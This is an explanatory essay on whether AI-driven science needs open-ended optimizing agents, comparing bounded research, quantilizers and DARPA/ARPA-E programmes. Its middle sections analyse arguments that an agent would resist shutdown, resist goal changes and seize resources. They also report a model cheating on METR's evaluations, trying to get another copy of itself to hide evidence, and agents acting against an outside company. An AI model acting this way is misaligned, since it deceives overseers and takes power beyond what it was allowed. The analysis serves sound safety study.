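# Whether scientific discovery and R&D require open-ended optimizing AI agents

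## What it means for research to be bounded or open-ended

Instructions in scientific research and development (R&D) vary widely in scope. A laboratory might be asked to test 200 compounds in a particular assay by June for $300,000 (an assay is a standard laboratory test, for instance one that measures whether a compound stops a protein from clumping). The job is finished when all 200 compounds have been tested, and any further work would go beyond the instruction. An instruction to cure Alzheimer's disease, by contrast, comes with no budget or list of things to try, and it is not obvious what a laboratory would have to show before it could stop.

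People usually handle an open-ended research instruction by dividing it into bounded tasks, such as grants, trials and programmes with an end date. AI systems might do science the same way. Or real discovery might require an AI system that pursues the open-ended aim itself, chooses its own methods and keeps improving its results for as long as it can.

The United States adopted a real version of the large instruction in its 2012 national plan. *NIA and the National Plan to Address Alzheimer's Disease*, from the National Institute on Aging, gives the plan's first goal as "Prevent and effectively treat Alzheimer's disease by 2025". Under that goal, Lamont and Okafor, two officials at the US health department, list a strategy of setting research priorities and milestones, starting with a regular research summit. By December 2024, the announced goal no longer included a date. The Administration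 for Community Living's *HHS Releases 2024 Update to the National Plan To Address Alzheimer's Disease* (2024) lists it as preventing and treating Alzheimer's disease and related dementias. GAO, the federal audit office, still lists prevention and effective treatment first among the long-term goals of the 2025 plan. The work was therefore never due to end in 2025, which was only the target date for the goal.

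Even "cure" can describe either a bounded or an open-ended goal. *Task AGI*, an Alignment Forum wiki entry on safer designs for advanced AI, uses "cure cancer" as an example of a limited order, one an AI system could complete with finite effort. That is right if "cure" means a treatment that reliably clears the disease without killing the patient. But if it means as few deaths as possible, the goal is open-ended, because there is always another death to prevent.

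### Three senses of "open-ended"

"Open-ended" can describe a research project's aim, question or schedule. In ambitious research all three are often open-ended, but any one of them can be open-ended without the others.

An aim has no upper limit when further progress always counts as better. *The advantage of not being open-ended*, a LessWrong post, gives the example "Improve this chess program as much as you can". Progress is easy to measure by having the new version play the old one, and the person giving the instruction can set a one-week deadline, but no playing strength counts as enough.

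A question has no measure of progress when researchers have no shared way to tell how much of the answer they have. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) uses "open-ended" in this sense, although every run of its AI agents stops after 300 steps. *EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 26 partly solved problems from six sciences, includes a good example, the question of why Antarctic shelf ice deforms differently under compression and under extension. A glaciologist could work on that for a month without knowing whether she was a tenth or nine tenths of the way there. The question does have a ceiling, because a complete explanation would leave nothing to add. Work on it in the benchmark also has an end, because each AI system gets one graphics processor, 1,000 iterations and four hours. By contrast, one of the tasks in *EurekAgent*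 (2026), a system for research with a numerical score, is to pack 26 circles as well as possible. Every arrangement gets a score, so the system can check after each attempt whether it has improved.

Work can be open-ended only in its schedule, meaning that nobody has planned when it will end. For example, a buoy might record the sea temperature every morning for as long as someone maintains it. Each day's work succeeds if the reading comes in, and one good reading is all anybody wants.

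A result about one of these properties is therefore weak evidence about another. If an AI system does badly on the ice-shelf puzzle in four hours, that shows a weakness on questions with no measure of progress, but it doesn't show how the system would act if given a goal with no upper limit.

"Open-ended" also has a technical meaning that matches none of the three. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) calls a system open-ended if an observer finds its stream of products both novel and learnable. The observer's error in predicting product T after studying the first t products is ℓ(t, T), and E is the average over chance.

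- Novelty: for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. Something harder to predict is always on its way.
- Learnability: for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Studying more of the past always helps.

A television showing random static fails the novelty requirement, because an observer who has learned the distribution of the noise has nothing more to learn, while one that jumps between unrelated channels isn't learnable. A system can also be open-ended for a limited time. AdA, an agent that learns to solve tasks in a simulated 3D world, kept producing new abilities for about a month of training before the novelty levelled off, and Hughes and colleagues count it as open-ended over that month. The definition doesn't mention an aim, so in principle a long series of small, separately funded jobs could satisfy it.

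### Four things to limit

Whoever commissions research can limit its aim, its deliverable, its resources and time, and the permitted actions. The compound screen is limited in all four ways. Its aim is to find out what these 200 compounds do in this assay, and its deliverable is a table. The budget is $300,000, the deadline is June, and the permitted actions are roughly "run the assay, in this laboratory, on these samples".

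A project's aim is easy to confuse with its deliverable. Everyone in the laboratory may want to rid the world of Alzheimer's disease, which is an open-ended aim, while the contract requires only the table. This mismatch is normal with human staff, but with an AI system it matters a good deal whether the system is trying to achieve the aim or produce the deliverable.

Of the limits on a task, people most often leave the permitted actions unstated. In an example from *The advantage of not being open-ended*, a chess enthusiast solving a puzzle does not ask whether he may threaten the other player with a knife, because the context already rules it out. LessWrong, drawing on Eric Drexler's work, defines an "AI service" as delivering bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. This definition limits the deliverable and the budget but leaves conduct to other rules.

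Some writers would limit what a system is able to do as well as what it is allowed to do. In *Limited AGI*, Yudkowsky observes that a system with limited tasks may need only limited material and mental powers, and warns that good limits of this kind are harder to design than they look. *Bounded AI might be viable*, an early 2025 post from the research group Convergence Analysis, proposes restricting a system's field of work and its effects inside and outside that field, and ensuring that people can interrupt it. Under this proposal, a model for drug research does not need to learn about politics. The post excludes fields that people understand poorly and where the possible damage is large, because nobody can check that the limits hold there.

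### Agents, optimizers and satisficers

An agent is a system that chooses its next action based on the results of its earlier actions. Geng and colleagues represent a run as a sequence (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …), where each o is an observation and each a an action. In the ice-shelf problem, the first observation is a set of puzzling facts about the ice. The agent sends a query to a simulator, gets a result, revises its hypothesis and sends another query. At the end, it submits a written explanation, a predictive program and a log of its experiments. A program that predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence and then stops is not an agent in this sense. An agent doesn't have to run at a large scale, since the loop can run for ten steps on a laptop.

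Optimizing means picking the option that makes some quantity as large as possible. When outcomes are uncertain, that quantity is usually expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* writes it as V(P) = Σ pᵢ·u(xᵢ), the sum of each possible outcome's value u multiplied by its probability p. If value is just money, a gamble with an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20 is worth €5 on average. If the chance of losing is two thirds instead, the gamble is worth nothing on average, so a maximizer picks the first gamble over the second.

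A satisficer sets a standard in advance, looks through the options, and takes one that meets it. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the idea in 1955 for decision-makers who cannot compare every option, and he called the standard an "aspiration level". If the standard in the compound screen is blocking 80% of the clumping, a satisficer might stop at compound 31, while a maximizer would test all 200 and pick the best.

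Searching a fixed list of compounds is a bounded job for both a satisficer and a maximizer, because both eventually finish. The maximizer's job becomes open-ended if it may add to the list, since the next compound might always be better. A satisficer's standard can also change. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) describes searchers who lower their standard when nothing meets it. A satisficer that instead raised its standard after every success would gradually come to resemble a maximizer. Mixtures of the two approaches are also common. For example, engineers building a classifier may maximize its accuracy while requiring only that its running time and false-alarm rate be acceptable.

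Limiting an agent's goal does not always limit the effort it puts into that goal. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in a wiki on AI alignment, illustrates this with the enchanted broomstick from Disney's *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, which has to fill a cauldron by 1 pm. Its utility is 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by then and 0 otherwise. The task has one cauldron, one deadline and a maximum score of 1, but the broomstick can still always find a reason to add more water. This is because it maximizes *expected* utility and can never be completely sure that the cauldron is full, since its cameras might be faulty. If it is 99.9% sure and another bucket would make it 99.95% sure, it adds the bucket, and it keeps going in this way until the workshop floods. A designer could make it stop sooner by subtracting a penalty for each bucket, but only if the designer had thought of everything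 that should be penalized.

If the broomstick accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95, it can fill the cauldron, be reasonably sure it is full, and stop. This removes the pressure towards endless effort but still permits excess. Flooding the workshop also passes the 0.95 test, and so does filling the cauldron properly and then wrecking the building at 1:05. The permitted actions therefore need a limit separate from the aim.

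### Three claims behind the question

The claim that science needs open-ended optimizing agents could mean that discovery is impossible without them, that it is possible without them but slower or worse, or that competition will favour them even if science could do well without them. Different evidence is relevant to each of these claims.

A single discovery by a bounded system would disprove the literal claim that bounded systems cannot make scientific discoveries, so its defenders have to say which discoveries they mean. *Bounded AI might be viable* cites AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, as a bounded system that already brings important benefits to biology. A defender can reply that AlphaFold is an instrument in other people's research, because people chose the problem and used the answers. The claim would have better support if well-funded bounded attempts kept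 failing on some type of problem and an open-ended agent then succeeded.

Hughes and colleagues come closest to a published argument that discovery requires open-ended optimizing agents. They argue that an artificial superhuman intelligence must be open-ended because people accumulate knowledge through endless invention. They add that a fixed set of training data is unlikely to supply this ability, because producing novelty requires continually adapting to what has already appeared. Even if they are right, this would not establish the requirement, for two reasons. Much discovery does not require superhuman intelligence, and open-endedness in their sense is not the pursuit of an uncapped goal, since they remark that open-ended systems often *lack* well-defined objectives. One of their examples, POET, keeps generating new obstacle courses and moves its agents between them, and those agents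 end up solving courses that direct optimization could not solve. This seems to support exploration, and it could even count against optimizers.

Testing whether bounded research is slower or poorer would mean giving the same AI model the same questions and changing only the limits. Existing benchmarks mostly don't do this. In *EurekaBench*, the AI model GPT-6 Astra nearly matched the human reference on predictive accuracy (47.4% against 48.8%) but fell far behind on scientific insight (29.4% against 69.7%). The agents had a four-hour limit, while the human figure reflects everything scientists have so far worked out about each problem, with no such limit. Some of the insight questions also come from that same human work, which favours the humans, so the gap does not show how much the time limit mattered. The reported number of calls per agent ranges from 55 to 206. If a call is roughly an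 iteration, the cap of 1,000 iterations did not hold the agents back, though the time limit may have.

According to Geng and colleagues, the agents fell short because they focused too narrowly on predictive accuracy and ran too few experiments to reduce their uncertainty. *TruthInsightBench* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Four coding agents built on the same model scored between 58.4 and 60.3 out of 100, and lost the most points on controls, robustness checks and attempts to prove themselves wrong. Neither result shows whether looser limits would have helped.

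Decision theory offers indirect evidence on the same claim. Artinger and colleagues reviewed more than 60 years of research on satisficing and found that it typically does worse than optimizing when the decision-maker knows all the options, outcomes and probabilities, but can do very well when nobody can list the possibilities in advance. Much of research seems closer to the second situation. However, the studies come from economics, psychology and management, where decisions such as choosing a supplier are very different from choosing a hypothesis.

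The competition claim is about incentives, so the evidence has to come from what companies build, what customers and funders pay for, and whether organizations that accept limits fall behind those that don't. *Bounded AI might be viable* states that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are not interested in systems that are safe because they are bounded, and expects them to keep pursuing whatever capabilities pay best. This is a judgment about motives from early 2025, and the post expresses the hope that a working alternative would change them. A commenter objected that persuading the leading companies would not be enough, since many others would soon be able to build powerful systems. The reply was that people's view of the risks and benefits depends partly on which kinds of AI are already in use.

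Strong sales of AI agents would not settle this either, because a customer can want a system that plans its own steps without wanting one whose goal has no upper limit. The competition claim also depends on the claim about speed and quality. If bounded research were just as fast and as good, companies would have much less reason to build open-ended systems, although they might still do so in the mistaken belief that it gives them an advantage.

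## The argument that an agent told to cure a disease will seek power

Some writers on AI safety think the choice between bounded and open-ended agents affects much more than how fast or how well science gets done. They argue that a sufficiently capable agent with almost any large goal, even a kind one like curing a disease, will have reasons to take control of resources and to stop people from switching it off. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, recall a version from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which an agent trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, turns the planet and everyone on it into computing equipment.

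### From a cure to a reason for taking control

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification and themselves from harm, and acquire resources. He calls these tendencies "drives" and expects them to appear unless designers explicitly counteract them.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this idea into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain means because those means raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people have no urge to fill out a tax return, but they have good reason to, since trouble with the tax office would interfere with many of their other goals.

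Suppose a laboratory builds an agent that plans well and whose only goal is to maximize the probability of a cure for Alzheimer's disease. Bostrom's five convergent means apply to it as follows.

1. The work will take years, and an agent that is off in year four can't contribute in year four. It therefore has a reason to keep running, even if its designers gave it no concern for its own survival.
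2. If the operators redirect it to malaria, it will stop working on Alzheimer's. By the standard of its present goal that is a loss, so it has a reason to prevent the change.
3. Better reasoning would help it choose better experiments, so it has a reason to improve its own abilities.
4. Better technology, such as a faster way to make and test compounds, would get more results from the same inputs.
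5. More money, computers and laboratory space would let it try more approaches at once.

Nothing in the list so far requires conflict, because the agent could ask for a bigger budget. Conflict arises if the people who own the laboratories and control the off switch refuse. An agent that cares only about the cure treats their refusal only as an obstacle. Bostrom concludes that such an agent cooperates as long as cooperation is the best way to reach its goal, and that its behaviour could change abruptly once it finds a better way.

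He also argues that even an agent without human vanity would seek more than modest resources, because it could always use extra matter and energy for faster computation, backup copies or defences.

Bostrom makes his largest claims about a superintelligent agent with no serious rivals. An agent that cannot easily acquire resources, or that competes with others of similar power, may find that expanding isn't worth the effort. The argument applies much less strongly to a research agent in an ordinary laboratory, where people can refuse its requests and cut its access, but it becomes more relevant as agents become harder to stop.

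### A theorem about most goals

Turner and colleagues set out to prove a version of the claim mathematically. They use a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the action chosen. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy gets the agent as much reward as the environment allows.

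They treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For an agent in state s, the definition is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

E is an average over possible reward functions R. V* is the largest total reward the agent can expect from s onwards, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't influence. The fraction in front converts the total into a reward per step.

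For example, let each state's reward be a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is the average of one random draw, 1/2. An agent that can either stay where it is or move permanently to one other state gets the better of two draws, so its power is 2/3.

There are infinitely many reward functions, so "most goals" needs a definition. Turner and colleagues take one reward function and consider the ways of shuffling its rewards among the states. Suppose the Alzheimer's agent can end up switched off, running its present laboratory or running a larger one, and the three rewards are 3, 2 and 1. There are six ways to assign them. Being switched off gets the top reward in two, so an optimal agent avoids it in the other four. With a thousand possible endings, each with a different reward, being switched off would be best in only one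 shuffle in a thousand.

Their main theorem generalizes this count. It applies to two sets of long-run outcomes when the larger contains a relabelled copy of the smaller and neither shares states with the remaining outcomes. For every reward function, at least as many shuffles favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Shutdown is a single outcome that leads nowhere else, so optimal agents tend to avoid it. The same reasoning applies to Pac-Man, where dying early closes off thousands of possible futures. Most ways of rewarding the game's states, including ways unrelated to its normal score, favour staying alive.

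The theorem assumes that the agent behaves optimally, which trained systems rarely do in complicated environments. It also assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and that the agent can always observe which one it is in. The agent must maximize its average reward over an unlimited future, so a finite delay doesn't lower that average. Finally, the environment must have the required symmetry between outcomes.

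Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold more widely, but they only conjecture that optimal agents will accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They also construct an environment in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions.

The largest gap in applying this argument to the Alzheimer's agent is that the result concerns most shuffles of a goal, while the agent has a goal that somebody chose. Most shuffles of "reward every state in which a cure exists" would reward an arbitrary collection of states that no laboratory would ask for. Under the original goal, a world with a cure and a switched-off agent could earn full reward, in which case the agent would have no reason to resist being switched off once the cure existed. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards, but warn that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage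 bad forms of power-seeking.

### Gallow's reply

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow challenges the step from "useful" to "likely to pursue". He points out that being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he won't try to become one because the time and the risk of failure outweigh the benefit. Some people answer that acquiring resources would have much smaller drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow replies that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so this answer assumes something about the agent's desires, which Bostrom says we can't infer from its intelligence alone.

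Gallow then tests the thesis with an imaginary superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are random. Every way the world could turn out gets a random degree of desirability, independent of the others and with the same average. In a one-off choice between two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. Gallow finds three biases when Sia has more options or faces a series of decisions.

Sia is somewhat more likely to choose options that leave less to chance. An option with one certain result may be very good or very bad for her, while the value of an option with many possible results tends to average out near the middle, so she ranks the certain option highest more often. The effect can be modest, as in one example where she chooses among three options with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

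In many decisions she is also more likely to keep her desires than to change them, because if she keeps them, her future self will choose what she now prefers. Gallow considers goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues, however, that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

The remaining bias is towards choices that lead to more choices. Suppose Sia sees a different prize each day, and the game ends when she takes one. She will take today's prize only if she prefers it to all the later ones, which is unlikely if there are many, so she will probably wait. This result agrees with Turner and colleagues about keeping options open, but Gallow denies that it amounts to self-preservation. The same bias makes Sia more likely to play Russian roulette if each round she survives brings another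 choice and the safe option ends the game.

Some of the disagreement comes from what the two models allow an agent to care about. In Turner and colleagues' model, rewards attach to states. Gallow lets his agent, Sia, care about her own choices too, so she might rather keep calculating digits of pi than interrupt her work to take over the world. He thinks real decisions are like this. He also warns that a more likely outcome can still be very unlikely. A person asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't say either.

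Both results are about agents whose goals nobody knows. A laboratory that builds an agent to cure Alzheimer's knows the goal, at least roughly, and can work out which actions would serve it. Gallow gives the example of an agent told to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible, for which hoarding resources would only cause delay. A cure is less reassuring. It may take decades, and money, computers and laboratories plainly help, so a year spent acquiring them could be worthwhile. Gallow's reply weakens the claim that almost any goal leads to power-seeking, but it doesn't show that this goal is safe. Whether it is safe depends on the drawbacks of seeking power, the alternatives and the chance of failure.

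### Why a goal with an end does not settle the matter

One response is to give the agent a finite goal, such as producing one treatment that passes one specified trial by 2035. Bostrom considers an even smaller goal, making 32 paperclips. An agent that maximizes expected utility could keep using resources after making them, to check that there were 32 and that they met the specification, for as long as no other action had a higher expected utility.

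In the drug trial, the agent could keep repeating the analysis or the trial itself to check that the treatment works. Each repeat uses staff, patients or computers, so even a goal that can be completed can create an endless demand for resources. In Turner and colleagues' model, an agent would always know whether it had reached a state with a successful treatment, so it would not need to check.

Bostrom adds the condition that the extra resources have no relevant cost to the agent. Suppose an agent has a 0.90 chance of success with its assigned laboratory, and seizing more resources would raise this to 0.97 at an extra cost of 10. Whether it seizes them depends on its decision rule.

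| Rule | Keep to the assigned laboratory | Seize more resources | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize the chance of success | 0.90 | 0.97 | Seize |
| Success is worth 100, minus costs | 90 | 97 − 10 = 87 | Keep |
| Success is worth 1,000, minus costs | 900 | 970 − 10 = 960 | Seize |
| Accept any plan with at least a 0.90 chance | Acceptable | Acceptable | Either |

The pure maximizer takes the resources because its rule ignores cost. An agent that weighs cost takes them only if the extra 0.07 probability of success is worth more than the cost of 10. That gain is worth 7 when success is worth 100, so the agent declines, and 70 when success is worth 1,000, so it takes them. The decision changes when success is worth about 143. A designer who values a cure by counting every future patient will probably assign it a value far above that.

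A harm affects the agent's decision only if the designer penalizes the agent for it. If seizing the resources also destroyed work worth 100 at other laboratories, an agent penalized for that damage would lose 110 in total by seizing them, so it would decline even when success is worth 1,000. Without the penalty, it would go ahead. Bostrom expects better technology to keep making resources easier to acquire, so a penalty that works today might be too weak later.

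The incentive to seize resources also depends on the risk of getting caught. If people would end the project on discovering the seizure, even the pure maximizer should leave the resources alone when the chance of discovery is above about 7%, because seizing them would then lower its overall chance of success below 0.90. Good oversight can remove the incentive without changing the goal, but only while the agent expects the oversight to work.

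The threshold alone does not ensure that the satisficer chooses safely. Using the assigned laboratory and the seizure both meet the 0.90 threshold, so its choice may depend on which plan it considers first. Lowering the threshold to 0.80 would still allow both plans, and raising it to 0.95 would leave only the seizure.

These calculations depend on the assumption that an action promotes a goal when it makes success more probable. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental convergence arguments need an account of what promoting a goal means. The designer of an agent programmed to maximize a probability has already supplied that account, but it is less clear that an AI system whose goals come from training would do these calculations at all.

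### Quantilizers and what they give up

Another option is to limit how hard an agent optimizes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) announced a proposal for agents called quantilizers, by the institute's researcher Jessica Taylor, which was presented at a 2016 workshop. Her abstract gives the example of an agent told to make money on the stock market that doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer chooses at random from the best actions within some reference behaviour, such as what people normally do in the same situation.

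For the Alzheimer's project, the reference behaviour might be 1,000 equally likely plans from experienced research directors. With q = 0.1, the agent ranks the plans by their estimated chance of success, keeps the top 100 and picks one at random. This raises each top plan's chance of being chosen from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If one of the 1,000 plans involves seizing another laboratory, the agent chooses it at most 1% of the time, whereas a maximizer would choose it every time if it ranked first.

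Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the general limit as Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q, where D(a) is the probability of action a under the reference behaviour and Q(a) is its probability under the quantilizer. With q = 0.1, no action, and therefore no outcome, is more than ten times as likely as under the reference behaviour. If the reference behaviour causes an average of k units of harm that the agent's score doesn't count, the quantilizer causes an average of at most k/q, or 10k. This guarantee requires the score's errors to be overestimates of how good actions are, with a limit on the size of any underestimates.

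The drawback is that the agent usually passes over the best plan it knows about. This may not matter much when good plans are common. For example, if the plans' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a random choice from the top tenth scores 0.95 on average.

The loss in performance is much larger when success depends on a rare idea. If only 1 in 10,000 of the directors' plans would lead to a cure, the quantilizer picks such a plan at most 1 time in 1,000. Setting q to 0.0001 would let it pick one every time, but could also make harmful plans up to 10,000 times as likely. The rule limits actions according to how unusual they are, so it can restrict a breakthrough as much as a disaster. People could partly get around this by having the agent write many proposals and reviewing them before anyone acts, but the reviewers would have to recognize both good ideas and dangerous ones.

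A quantilizer also inherits the faults of its reference behaviour. If one plan in twenty involves faking data, half of the plans the quantilizer chooses could involve it. On long projects, the limit has to apply to the whole plan, because an agent that quantilizes separately at two successive steps could make some sequence of actions 100 times as likely. In a comment thread on Forethought's newsletter, a supporter of risk-averse AI calls training a quantilizer an open problem.

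Carey tested the idea in three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, although the real aim was to travel forward and keep going. In another, a pinball program could earn points by trapping the ball between bumpers. Quantilizers did better on the real aim than ordinary optimizers in all three tasks. With the hopping robot, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat simply imitating people, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in pinball and car driving. Pinball was the only task in which the theoretical guarantee applied. The tests support quantilizing over pursuing a bad score without restriction, but they give little evidence that quantilizers would be good at finding something new.

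### What AI systems have done so far

The formal arguments describe ideal agents, so they don't establish whether real AI systems behave this way. The best-documented related behaviour is gaming a score, which means scoring well without doing what the designer intended. Carey describes an AI system that played a boat-racing game by going in a small circle to hit the same boost repeatedly instead of finishing the race. It got a high score without gaining any lasting power.

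More capable systems also do this. In June 2026, METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR tried to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. The test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

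METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model improved its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task did not allow. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, and the estimate depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts.

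| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's abilities. The highest is more than 20 times the lowest, even though the model and tasks were the same. METR also notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

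In July 2026, OpenAI agents acted against an outside company during a bounded evaluation. Evidently, limiting what a task must produce and how long it lasts does not guarantee limits on what an agent does to complete it.

Such behaviour supports one part of the argument about the Alzheimer's agent by showing that some AI systems use forbidden means when these improve their results. A research agent might similarly fake a trial result or break into a database. The behaviour is much weaker evidence that AI systems seek power for a long-term aim. An agent gaming a score needs only what will raise that score, and may have no use for it afterwards, whereas a long-term aim would give an agent reasons to gather money, access or influence for later, even if doing so lowered its current score.

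A single forbidden action often fits both explanations. Researchers could try to tell them apart by guaranteeing an agent full marks and seeing whether it still collects access it doesn't need, or by offering it a choice between a higher score now and more control over later tasks. They could also check whether it resists shutdown after its score is final. METR's evaluation was not designed to settle this, since it focused on what the model could do rather than its motives.

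METR distinguishes the model's overt cheating and concealment from "systematic powerseeking", which it regards as more worrying. It finds the visible misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI's monitoring caught it and would probably catch worse tendencies too. However, OpenAI also told METR that the model had tried to tell another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. Hiding evidence could serve a long-term aim, or it could just protect a score. METR says it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

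## DARPA, ARPA-E and ARPA-H: ambitious research run as finite programmes

The imaginary Alzheimer's agent both holds an open-ended aim and does the research, two jobs that governments often give to different people. The US Department of Defense founded the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, to prevent technological surprises. No amount of research can complete that mission. DARPA pursues it by funding programmes of a few years at companies, universities and laboratories, and then starting new ones.

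*Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) compares DARPA with ARPA-E, a Department of Energy agency built on the same model and first funded in 2009. It finds that both agencies have a flexible organization, let managers design their own programmes, give them freedom to choose projects, and manage each project closely after it starts. At the time DARPA spent about $3 billion a year and had roughly 100 programme managers.

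### A stealth aircraft, from idea to hand-over

Cheney and Van Atta, in *DARPA’s Process for Creating New Programs*, trace the programme that produced the first stealth aircraft. By the early 1970s, Soviet air defences had become so good that American planners doubted their aircraft could get through. In 1974 a Pentagon official, Chuck Myers, mentioned to Robert Moore of DARPA the idea of a combat aircraft that radar could barely detect. Moore assigned Ken Perko, whom DARPA had recently recruited from the Air Force, to find designs.

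DARPA wanted to cut aircraft's radar visibility by an order of magnitude, but most aircraft companies offered only slight improvements. DARPA funded small preliminary studies at three companies, then three formal study contracts. Lockheed, which DARPA had not invited, asked to take part without pay.

By the summer of 1975, only Lockheed and Northrop had credible designs. Perko, Moore and DARPA's director, George Heilmeier, decided that only a flight demonstration would convince people. Heilmeier refused to go ahead without the Air Force, which saw little use for such an aircraft and had other priorities, including the fighter that became the F-16. The Air Force agreed once it was promised that the money would not come from its existing programmes. The second phase, called Have Blue, began in 1976 with Lockheed as the only contractor.

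Have Blue aircraft flew successfully in 1977, showing that it was possible to build and fly a stealthy plane. The Air Force then took over the work under a new programme and had four years to produce operational aircraft. It received the first F-117A in 1981 and had deployed 59 by 1990.

A military can always want aircraft that are harder to detect, so the goal behind DARPA's research on them had no upper limit. DARPA could still stop after a demonstration because another organization took over the remaining work.

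Have Blue is a favourable example. Cheney and Van Atta chose cases they could easily get information about, and they warn that DARPA publicizes its successes more than its failures. Have Blue shows that a finite programme can produce a radical technology, but not how often this happens.

### The manager's term and Heilmeier's questions

Programme managers come from universities, companies or other parts of government and usually stay for three to five years. At ARPA-E, which calls them programme directors, the standard term is three years. Designing a programme and getting it approved can take 18 months of that, so each director typically creates only one.

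The fixed term may affect what managers try to get for themselves. Former ARPA-E directors told the committee behind the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) that the deadline motivated them to find and support promising ideas, whereas people in long-term posts often build constituencies or protect their independence. A manager who leaves in three years has less reason than Bostrom's agents to gather resources for later. But the evidence is only what a few former directors said about themselves.

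To get a programme approved at DARPA, a manager should be able to answer a set of questions that Heilmeier wrote when he was director, from 1975 to 1977. In paraphrase, they are:

1. What are you trying to do, in words free of jargon?
2. How do people do it now, and what are the limits of that?
3. What is new in your approach, and why should it work?
4. Who would care if you succeeded?
5. What are the risks?
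6. What will it cost?
7. How long will it take?
8. What are the mid-term and final "exams"?

The questions about cost, time and exams turn an ambition into a bounded task. ARPA-E's 2010 BEEST programme, an example used in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024), illustrates this. It sought electric-vehicle batteries that would store more than 200 watt-hours per kilogram and 300 per litre, and cost no more than $250 per kilowatt-hour, when lithium-ion systems typically cost $800 to $1,200. The programme had $35 million and funded ten teams. Drivers would always welcome a better battery, but each team had fixed targets to reach.

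The numerical targets a programme sets can stay in use after it ends. GRIDS, an ARPA-E programme on storing electricity for the grid, funded only ideas with a projected cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour. According to Azoulay and colleagues, the industry then adopted that figure as a benchmark.

### Choosing projects and steering them

ARPA-E asks outside experts to score proposals, but its directors do not have to follow the scores. Goldstein and Kearney found that about half of the projects directors chose between 2009 and 2015 would have lost on scores alone. Directors tended to pick proposals that the experts disagreed about, especially if at least one expert was enthusiastic. On short-term measures, the low-scoring projects did as well as the others on average.

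This is encouraging for bounded research because it suggests that a limited budget and a deadline don't force a funder to choose safe ideas. A quantilizer would usually pass over a rare good idea, but ARPA-E relies on a person to spot it. However, the finding covers only early results, and energy technologies can take decades to affect the market.

After choosing the projects, managers stay closely involved. Joshua Elliott, a DARPA manager from 2017 to 2023, describes the routine in Statecraft's *How to Run Good DARPA Programs*. Everyone in a programme, sometimes as many as 200 people, met every six months. Working-group calls took place five times a week, and managers often spent a whole day visiting a single team. DARPA's leaders generally reviewed each programme once a year.

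Managers can also change the method partway through. Elliott had spent $10 million to $12 million over four years on software that extracted causal knowledge from text. When large language models arrived, he replaced most of it with a fine-tuned model, which worked as well or better on the first attempt. He calls this a kind of technical failure because he had not foreseen how fast the field would move. The project's purpose stayed the same, but a contract that fixed the method would have kept him paying for obsolete software.

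At ARPA-E, each team and its director agree before the project starts on milestones, which are results the project must show by set dates. Some are go/no-go milestones, and a team that misses one may lose its funding. Every quarter the director rates the project green if it is on track, yellow if it has missed milestones but can recover, and red if it has missed a go/no-go milestone and may not recover. The National Academies note that directors have the authority and the obligation to recommend ending projects that fail to meet expectations.

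### What happened to ARPA-E's projects

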